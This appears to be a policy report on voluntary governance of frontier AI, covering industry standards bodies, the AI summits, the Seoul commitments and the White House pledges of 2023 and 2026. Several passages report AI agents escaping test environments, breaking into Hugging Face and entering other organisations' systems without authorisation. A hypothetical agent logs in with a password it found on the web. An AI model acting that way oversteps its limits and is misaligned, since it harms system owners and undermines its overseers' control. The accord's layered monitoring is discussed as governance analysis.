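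The planned body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that its standards would cover certifying outside auditors, reporting safety incidents and the tests a model must undergo before release. The table compares this plan with Hassabis's proposal and FINRA.

| Power | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Planned authority, as reported in September 2026 |
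|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for every US brokerage firm; more than 3,000 members | Voluntary testing at first, later a condition of selling a model in the US | Three founders; no law would make others join |
| Rule-making | Writes rules that have the force of law | Develops tests and decides which models count as frontier | Writes standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
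| Inspection | Examines firms and investigates suspected breaches | Tests models itself before release | Certifies outside auditors; their right of access is unsettled |
| Penalties | Fines, repayment to customers, suspension, permanent bans | Loss of the US market, if testing becomes compulsory | None announced |
| Government supervision | The SEC approves rules, can change them and hears appeals | A federal agency | None |

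The planned authority resembles FINRA mainly in that it would write standards. A broker that shuts out FINRA's examiners can't stay in business, whereas AI developers now decide which outsiders may test a model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers usually grant this access one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. A private body could still acquire some power if its members signed contracts requiring them to admit auditors and setting penalties for breaches. Whether the three companies will sign such contracts matters more than how closely the authority's structure follows FINRA's.

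In Thomas's example of how a supervised body might work, a developer's new model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The rules then require further tests, and if the results are inadequate, the developer must add protections or withhold the model. If the developer releases it anyway, the body can suspend the model and fine the company. If the body does nothing, the government agency can go to court itself. Under the September plan, by contrast, the authority might only be able to complain or withdraw its approval, and no agency would step in if it failed to act.

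A law could make cloud providers do much of the enforcement. Thomas suggests forbidding them to offer a foreign model unless the body has certified the version on sale in the United States. He would also raise the body's budget by charging companies that supply computing power, so that the body depended less on any one developer. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft instead agreed privately to refuse a competitor's model, they could face an antitrust suit for organising a boycott.

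### Common rules and the companies that write them

The main argument for joint rules is that they can remove the reward for cutting corners. Suppose two developers each have a model ready, and proper testing takes two months. If only one tests, the other gets a two-month head start with customers. If both skip the tests, neither gains a lead and the public gets two poorly tested models. Neither developer wants to wait alone, but both might prefer a rule that makes them both wait.

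Thomas thinks this explains why Anthropic dropped its stopping rule in 2026, but overstates the case in writing that competition "left it no choice". Anthropic also blamed ambiguous tests, and both it and OpenAI later paused work to their own disadvantage without any joint rule. Still, those pauses were short, and companies can resist competition for a few weeks more easily than for a year. OpenAI's framework also still lets it relax its requirements if a rival is careless.

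Joint rules have this effect only if they bind a company's main rivals. Musk's xAI was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum in April, and no private American body can compel a Chinese developer to join. The penalty for breaking the rules must also outweigh the benefit of a head start. According to Kahn, Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. Having to suspend its best model would probably hurt a frontier developer more than any fine FINRA would impose on a broker.

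The companies may also need legal protection to agree on strict rules. Congress has provided for bodies like FINRA in law, so rival brokers can set common standards without breaking antitrust law. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement with similar protection until Congress acts. Without such protection, the planned authority might find it safest to avoid the rules that would slow its members down most.

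The chief objection is that the largest companies will write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but questioned who would write them and whose interests they would protect. For example, a rule that companies must be able to withdraw any powerful model after release would barely affect Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep the weights of their strongest models private, but it would shut out a competitor that publishes its weights. Such a rule also has a real safety argument, because nobody can recall published weights, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the companies behind it wanted safety or less competition.

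Thomas replies that frontier models already need billions of dollars of computing power, so the cost of complying with safety rules would not keep many newcomers out. This answers the worry about expensive paperwork, but it works less well for a rule like the one on withdrawal, which could ban a competitor's whole way of doing business. His better answer is that a supervising agency and a public comment period would let competitors object before a rule took effect, though the September plan has no supervising agency.

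A body that depends on its members for money may also go easy on them. FINRA's record gives some grounds for this concern, even though the SEC oversees it. Kahn reports that in the first year FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it applied the label to none, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's 3,000. A few staff could watch them all closely, but losing one member's fees would hurt the body's budget far more.

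The proposals for protecting such a body's independence differ mainly over money. Thomas would accept industry funding but give independent board members a majority, as FINRA does with 12 public seats to 10 for the industry. Nguyen and colleagues consider board seats insufficient, partly because public members' interests can shift over time. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would allow no industry money for defining "safe" and would have outside institutions run the tests. Their proposal protects independence better, but it would need funding from outside the industry.

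Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary rules when Hassabis proposed them, but wanted independent audits of compliance and a clear plan for making the rules compulsory. The September plan includes auditors, but without a government partner, the three companies can't promise that their rules will ever bind anyone who doesn't want to join.

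## International gatherings and the pledges they produced

The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority each include only a few companies, all of them American. A government summit can bring in many more. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu agreed to the same promises as OpenAI and Google.

Diplomats call this kind of meeting a multi-stakeholder gathering because governments meet with companies, universities and civil society (charities, unions and campaign groups). The host chooses the subject and the guests. Officials, or an organisation the host trusts, draft a text, and the companies' lawyers and policy staff negotiate over it in private, usually before anyone travels. The meeting mainly gives the negotiators a deadline and the companies an audience. The British and South Korean governments published the company promises on the first day of the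 Seoul summit. India's technology minister announced another set at an opening ceremony in 2026, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). In both cases the companies must have settled the wording earlier.

Some participants at AI summits sign the pledge, others endorse it more loosely, and others only attend. News reports often don't distinguish between these groups. The summits have no permanent staff to check afterwards whether companies kept their promises, and each host sets a new agenda.

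### Four summits, from safety to impact

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Date | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 | 16–20 February 2026 |
| Host | UK | South Korea and UK | France, with India as co-chair | India |
| Governments' text | Bletchley Declaration, from 28 countries and the EU | Seoul Declaration, from 10 countries and the EU | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, from about 60 countries | New Delhi Declaration, from 89 countries and international organisations |
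| Companies' promise | To let governments test models before release | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | No joint promise on frontier safety | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments |
| Deadline for companies | None | A published safety framework by the Paris summit | The Seoul deadline fell due | None widely reported |

Britain invited about 150 people to a summit at Bletchley Park to discuss the most serious risks of frontier models. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta attended, along with a few research institutes and campaign groups. But more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter complaining that the summit had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI.

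Four developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The summit chair's statement recorded this understanding but set no date and did not define access. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Without a date, the companies could say they were still working on it.

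The Seoul summit kept safety on the agenda but added innovation and inclusivity. At the next summit, in Paris, France gave much more prominence to the economy, the environment and public access to AI. The heads of several leading developers attended, and some companies backed Current AI, a new foundation for AI in the public interest, but the companies made no joint promise about frontier models. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the governments' statement. Britain objected that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

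The New Delhi summit was closer to a trade fair. The consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports more than 300,000 registered delegates, over 500 sessions and more than 100 senior executives. India organised the summit around three themes, "People, Planet, and Progress", and seven working groups, one of them on safe and trusted AI. This time both the United States and China endorsed the declaration.

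Companies made two promises in New Delhi. The first was to study how people use AI and to "generate evidence that supports policymaking", as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes it. The second was to test how well models work in different languages and cultural settings. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta took part alongside Indian developers such as Sarvam, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published usage studies in 2025, so the first promise largely committed them to continuing that work. The second could matter more than any of the Seoul commitments to people such as a farmer who asks for advice in Marathi.

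Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, describes a shift in the summits' focus from existential risk at Bletchley to real-world impact in New Delhi. The shift made sense because most countries have no frontier developer, and their governments want to know whether AI will work in their languages and how it will affect jobs. But the broader agenda left less room for the risks that only a few companies can control. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a move away from "theoretical hazards", though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months later.

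### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the most specific pledges that companies have made at any of these summits. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France. Outsiders can check whether a company published its framework on time, even without access to the company.

Sixteen companies agreed at first. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, Britain added the chip designer Nvidia, the American developer Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, according to the news service MLex (2025).

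The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered clauses.

| Clause | What the companies undertook | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Whether an assessment exists, but seldom when the company made it |
| II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain them and give examples | The published framework |
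| III | To explain how protections, including security for unreleased weights, will keep risks within the thresholds | The explanation, but not whether the protections work |
| IV | To set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy it | The procedure; a breach would be visible only if the company disclosed the risk |
| V | To keep investing in their ability to do all this | Very little, since the clause names no amount |
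| VI | To assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | The roles, if published, but rarely the resources |
| VII | To report publicly on how they carry out clauses I to VI, except where this would raise risks or reveal too much commercial information | The reports, but not whether the company used the exceptions fairly |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and compliance, "if at all" | The explanation, even if it is that no outsider takes part |

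The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as testing their systems with simulated attacks, protecting model weights and helping users recognise AI-made images. Most of the list was already in the 2023 White House commitments.

Clause II is less demanding than it looks, because each company chooses the thresholds it must explain. It does so with advice from "trusted actors" such as its own government where appropriate. At Seoul, governments planned to work on common thresholds in time for the Paris summit, which would have left companies less room to choose convenient ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the thresholds would be decided in France, but the Paris summit produced no common thresholds.

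Clause IV contains the strongest promise, that in the extreme case a company will not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. The clause makes no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead. OpenAI's provision about careless rivals and Anthropic's policy of weighing its lead before delaying are both hard to reconcile with this clause, which the two companies accepted in Seoul. But the Seoul text lets companies change their approach to any of the clauses if they make the change public and give reasons, and Anthropic did both in February 2026. A critic could fairly call Anthropic's new policy a retreat from the Seoul promise but would have trouble proving a breach.

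Like Amazon's own framework, the commitments don't cover other developers' models that a signatory hosts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed, but they promised to develop and deploy "their" frontier models responsibly, and no clause mentions renting out computing power or hosting another company's model. The commitments also define frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory whose models trail the leaders could argue that most of the clauses do not yet apply to it.

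### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, rich democracies, began work on AI under Japan's presidency in 2023, after a summit in Hiroshima. On 30 October of that year, it published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Several of the code's eleven actions overlap with the Seoul commitments, such as assessing risks, protecting models and reporting what the models can and cannot do. Others cover personal data and intellectual property, which those commitments leave out.

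Governments wrote the code and called on companies to follow it, so it had no list of signatories when it appeared. It has no provision for companies to name the point at which they would stop developing a model, and it set no date for a first result. For more than a year, outsiders could not easily tell which companies were using it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compares the policies of mostly rich countries, launched a public reporting tool in February 2025, on the same day that Britain added the four companies to the Seoul list. A company answers a standard questionnaire about matters such as how it identifies risks and secures its models, and the OECD publishes the answers. MLex reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed the tool.

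Companies all answer the same questions in the OECD's questionnaire, so a reader can compare their answers side by side and notice if one is evasive. Comparison is much harder under the Seoul commitments, because each company writes its framework in its own format and a reader has to work out whether one firm's "High" resembles another's "Critical". Companies can also update their OECD reports, while the Seoul commitments have no second deadline. But the companies write the answers themselves and the OECD does not inspect laboratories to check them, so a company could describe excellent security in its report while agents were escaping from its test machines.

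Summit organizers who want better evidence could combine the two approaches by asking named companies to promise to answer the same questions by the same date. Somebody would still have to verify the answers.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest text came from King Charles III, who met AI leaders on 17 September 2026 at Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 30 were invited, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. OpenAI sent its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and the British government sent its AI minister. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026) adds that civil society was represented.

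A royal official had said beforehand that the King would listen rather than give his views, but in his prepared remarks the King asked the executives for reassurance "that we will not lose control of our destiny" (Chan, 2026, *The king and AI*).

Here the meeting came first and the drafting second. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, developed the text with the participants in confidential talks over the autumn. It published the result on 4 December, and the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace. The ten principles, in brief, are:

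1. AI is essential to human progress.
2. Caution is common sense at the frontier.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Those with power over AI have responsibilities and should have to answer for how they use it.
5. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest.
6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. Designers should make AI safe, honest and transparent from the start.
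8. People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
9. AI can and should create more fulfilling work.
10. AI can and should improve education for young and disadvantaged people.

The first principle is an opinion about AI, and the sixth only defines how widely the others apply. Most of the rest do not specify who must act. If AI fails to create more fulfilling work, for instance, a developer, an employer or a government's training policy might be to blame.

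The full document gives "practical implications" under each principle, and these are more useful. According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which relies on Politico's reporting, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. Anyone could check whether a hospital offers such an appeal, but the hospital would have to provide it, not the companies at the palace. The document also contains a warning that data centres built without consulting local people, or in ways that harm the environment, may not be sustainable. This concerns cloud providers directly, though it reads more like advice than a promise.

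Reports disagree on whether companies signed the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC for a list of "signatories" that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) cites an AI Weekly report that no company formally signed and that royal sources spoke of "voluntary support".

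The organiser's announcement supports the second account. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon "contributed to the development" of the principles. It also quotes George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, as saying "We welcome" the principles. But it lists no signatories and mentions no signing, so it is not evidence that any of the companies signed.

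If Microsoft ignored clause II of the Seoul commitments, critics could say it had broken a promise made under its own name. Ignoring a Dumfries House principle could still embarrass the company, since some of its people helped draft the text, but Microsoft could reply that it had never agreed to be bound by it.

The Ditchley Foundation says the principles aim to build trust in AI and to "frame human values and limits against which we might judge our choices", not to prescribe a system of regulation. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Hassabis valued the initiative because "it looks beyond regulation" to questions about values and international cooperation. Thesis9 reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell also welcomed the principles, but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could not go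 on acting as though they alone decided what happens.

The King said the drafting involved robust debate and some disagreement. Confidentiality probably made it easier for rivals to speak frankly, but it also hides which company opposed what. The public cannot know, for example, whether someone proposed a signed promise with a date and others refused.

### What a gathering can do without enforcement

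The Seoul commitments are the best example of a summit changing what companies do. They gave developers a common vocabulary, so that terms such as "threshold" and "safety framework" meant roughly the same thing in Abu Dhabi as in San Francisco. This makes it easier to compare companies' rules, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) does so. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in February 2025, probably because the Paris summit was that month.

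Gatherings also attract attention, which was most of what the King could offer. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey's AI institute, who credits the prestige of Buckingham Palace and Britain's independence from the two leading AI powers. A chief executive who would ignore a campaign group's letter may travel abroad to meet a king or a prime minister. But attending takes little effort, and the company gets good publicity whether or not anything changes as a result.

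Host governments also have reasons to avoid criticizing the companies they invite, since they may want them at the next event and perhaps want their investment. After the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, given that three developers had reportedly not provided the access they agreed to at Bletchley. The ministry replied that the new agreements "speak for themselves" and called the commitments "a historic first". METR, rather than any host government, kept a public list of which signatories had and had not published frameworks.

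Summits have no power to inspect a company's records, fine it or stop it from releasing a model. They can also do little about companies that don't sign their pledges. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the twenty Seoul signatories at the end of 2025, so even if every signatory had kept its pledges, some of the strongest models with public weights would not have been covered.

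Britain is about to take over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. ABC News reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes G20 leaders will approve a global agreement on AI in Manchester in November 2027, though according to Thesis9 he thinks waiting until then would be too slow. An agreement between governments would bind a developer only if the developer's own country made it law. For most frontier developers that country is the United States, which refused to sign the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi one a year later.

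## The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026 compared

Most frontier developers are American, and the US government has twice accepted promises from them instead of passing a federal law on frontier AI. President Joe Biden announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies on 21 July 2023. President Donald Trump signed a much shorter accord with six companies on 29 September 2026. The 2023 text mostly lists what a company should do about its models, while the 2026 text mostly covers who should check the company's work.

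### Eight commitments under three headings

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice-President Harris called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for making safe products. By July those four companies had agreed to a set of commitments, along with Amazon, Meta and Inflection AI, a start-up that made the chatbot Pi. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a White House fact sheet, groups them under safety, security and trust.

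| Heading | What the companies committed to do |
|---|---|
| Safety | Test systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks |
| Safety | Share information about managing risks with other companies, governments, civil society and academics |
| Security | Invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff |
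| Security | Make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws |
| Trust | Develop ways for users to know when AI made something, such as watermarks |
| Trust | Report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fail and which uses are appropriate |
| Trust | Prioritise research on risks to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy |
| Trust | Build and use advanced AI to help with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change |

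Some of these commitments require a specific act that outsiders can look for, such as publishing a report on a new model. Others require only effort. For example, a company that hired one extra security guard could say that it had invested in protecting its model weights.

The full text of the commitments contains a limit that the fact sheet leaves out. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of models at that frontier include OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. On the day they signed, the companies therefore did not have to report publicly under this pledge on any model that their customers could use. This was partly common sense, since pre-release testing was no longer possible for models already released. But the word "overall" could exempt a specialised model that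 was unusually good at designing viruses and poor at everything else.

The limit's effect also depends on what the "current" frontier means. If it means the frontier of July 2023, as the named examples suggest, the pledge now covers almost every new general-purpose model from a leading company, because even cheap models overtook GPT-4 long ago. If the frontier moves with the market, the pledge never covers a developer whose models always come second.

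Eight more companies made similar commitments on 12 September 2023. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. The companies that joined later were more varied than the first group. Palantir, for example, mainly builds software around other developers' models, so promises about testing frontier models before release barely applied to it.

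In the White House fact sheet, the Biden administration presented the commitments as a first step and said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Biden signed the order that October, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress passed no general law on frontier models. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. On that wording, the 2023 promises still stand, although a company could argue that European and state laws have replaced parts of them.

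### How the 2026 accord came about

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump opposed new safety rules, and Congress was deadlocked.

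*Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that the idea for an accord came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. It reportedly grew out of his conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, about a week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and sent round a draft before Trump's lunch for technology executives on 29 September. Huang helped win over the other guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

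All of these sources are anonymous and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but the two outlets' accounts agree and Politico had five sources. If they are right, the 2026 accord was drafted within the industry, whereas the government drafted the 2023 commitments. A company that drafts its own promise can choose one it expects to keep, and there are some signs of this in the accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before. But a modest draft from within the industry may have been the only kind that Elon Musk and OpenAI, which he has sued, would both sign within a week.

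Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk signed, as did Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Sundar Pichai for Google. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking at an OpenAI event. Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of his company SpaceX, so later government statements list SpaceX instead. xAI was the only one of the six companies that had not joined the 2023 commitments.

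The document has two names. Trump posted it online as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the other name, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

### The four layers of control

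The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Most of it describes four layers of checking that companies training and deploying frontier models should have. It also allows for later "laws and regulations" and has the companies meet regularly to develop standards, which overlaps with the work of a standards body that three of them were already planning.

The first layer is internal controls, which track a model's capabilities and alignment during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems. The second is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find. The third is an independent external auditor who assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone else and must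 make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The security alert that OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed before the Hugging Face breach shows how the layers might work together. Under the accord, the alert would belong to the first layer. The internal team would then ask whether anyone had dealt with the cause, and might have overruled the on-call staff if it had the authority. The auditor and the board committee would probably have learned of the alert too late, because the agents broke into Hugging Face only two weeks afterwards. The auditor and committee would help by noticing, over several months, that staff kept dismissing alerts.

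The accord has a similar structure to the checks that American listed companies apply to their accounts, which involve internal controls, staff who test them, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. Unlike those checks, the accord has no legal force. A law requires companies to check their accounts, regulators inspect the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison.

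But the accord does cover training, which the 2023 commitments largely missed because their central promise was to test systems before release. This part of the accord responds most directly to the break-ins of summer 2026.

### Microsoft and Amazon did not sign

Stan reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Neither company is known to have explained why publicly. They may have objected to the terms, or they may have wanted more time to study a draft that was only days old. On 3 December, the government's list of signatories still had the same six companies.

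Amazon and Microsoft were among the first seven companies to make commitments in 2023, and those promises remain. Claude and OpenAI's models are also covered by their developers' promises, whichever cloud they run on. But neither Amazon nor Microsoft has promised the president an external auditor or a board committee for its own models, which include Amazon's Nova.

Their absence also leaves it unclear how the accord applies to cloud providers. It addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, but Amazon deploys Claude on Bedrock without having trained it. If Amazon had signed, critics could have asked whether its auditor should examine how AWS looks for misuse of Claude. Of the three big cloud providers, Google is now the only one they can ask such a question, and it could answer that the accord applies only to models it trains itself.

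### The deadlines of December 2026

The September text had no dates. Trump said at the time that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and within a week he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which also includes Vice-President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

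On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed a timetable, which the White House published that evening. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). The White House said the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

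Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". For outsiders this is true of the roadmap, because the announcements are public and anyone can count on 1 January how many of the six companies have made one. The auditor is harder to check unless the company names it, and the words "aim to" would let a company say it had tried even if its committee never met.

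The order of the dates is also awkward, because an auditor hired in December may have no minimum standards to check against until the end of January, and the board committee could review compliance before the standards exist. This may not matter much if the auditor spends the first month learning how the company works. The larger problem is that audits have no completion deadline. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, let the audit run for years and still meet every published deadline. There is also no penalty for missing a deadline.

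### The two texts side by side

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord, with the December dates |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety, security and effects on society, including bias, privacy and AI-made media; several commitments cover only models beyond the 2023 frontier | Controls on frontier models, in training as well as after release |
| Exactness | Eight kinds of action, with few amounts or standards | Four layers of control; the content of the minimum standards is left open |
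| Deadlines | None, though the companies were to start at once | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 for setting up the layers; none for finishing an audit |
| Disclosure | Public reports on abilities, limits and suitable uses | A public roadmap; the auditors report to a board committee |
| Outside checking | Independent experts do some of the testing, and outsiders can report flaws | An external auditor assesses whether the controls work |
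| Consequences of a breach | No penalty | No penalty; "morally binding", according to Trump |

The 2026 accord is better than the 2023 commitments on dates and on who does the checking, but it gives the public less information. News reports of its terms mention no duty to publish an audit, even in summary. The accord also omits bias, privacy and the labelling of AI-made media. The 2023 commitments still cover those subjects for five of the accord's six signatories, but the sixth, xAI, never made them.

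Neither text specifies a test result that would stop a release. In 2023 the companies promised to test their models, but a company could keep that promise and still release a model that had done badly. The 2026 accord goes somewhat further by requiring the board committee to make sure that the company fixes any problems, but it doesn't require the company to delay the release until they are fixed. The Seoul commitments of 2024 are stricter than either, because companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all in extreme cases.

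Both texts also contain phrases that companies can satisfy in opposite ways. In 2023 the companies agreed that model weights should "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". Provided each company considered the risks, OpenAI could satisfy this by keeping the weights of GPT-4 private, and Meta could satisfy it by publishing the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download, as it had done three days before the announcement. The phrase requires companies to consider the risks but lets them decide whether to release the weights, which is probably why both could accept it.

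The accord's equivalent is the requirement that models should not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". Suppose a developer asks an agent to find a government statistic, and the agent comes across a working password on a public web page. One company could decide that any system its staff have not approved in advance is off limits, so its controls would have to stop the agent from logging in. Another could tell its agents to use whatever access they find unless a system is expressly forbidden. Its controls would allow the login, and the company could tell its auditor that they had worked as intended, even though the owner of the government website might consider the access unintended.

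The December statement changed the wording to "unexpected ways", which is no clearer. Whether an action is unexpected depends on what staff foresaw, and since the summer of 2026 any sensible developer expects its agents to attempt break-ins occasionally. A company is unlikely to defend a real intrusion by saying it was expected, but an auditor would need to know whether to count it as unexpected.

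### Supporters and critics of the accord

The administration's supporters liked the accord because it was not regulation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text supports that reading, and it also leaves decisions about safety to each company. It states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

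*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Sacks, who treated the job as done, with Amodei, who told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start". Both sides can find support in the accord's sentence on future laws, which says only that codifying the steps "may make sense" over time. Biden's officials went further and said they would seek legislation, but no federal law resulted.

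Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, was also favourable. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

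Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Jia pointed to the hacking incidents and warned that their consequences would grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, argued that Americans would face less risk only with "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" that push developers into unsafe decisions.

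The accord offers none of these. It neither creates nor removes liability, and Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. It calls for six rivals to set up the same checks, but a company that stops to fix a problem its auditor found will still lose ground in the race to the other five. The voluntary pauses of 2026 suggest that Pascal's "only" is too strong, though they were too short to rebut the rest of his argument.

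Trump's defence of self-policing fits poorly with the document he signed. He told reporters that AI models are so complex that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." He may have meant government inspectors, but an external auditor would face the same difficulty. Trump also named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could catch people who misuse AI. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, whose work includes pursuing companies that mislead their customers.

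## How far companies have kept their promises

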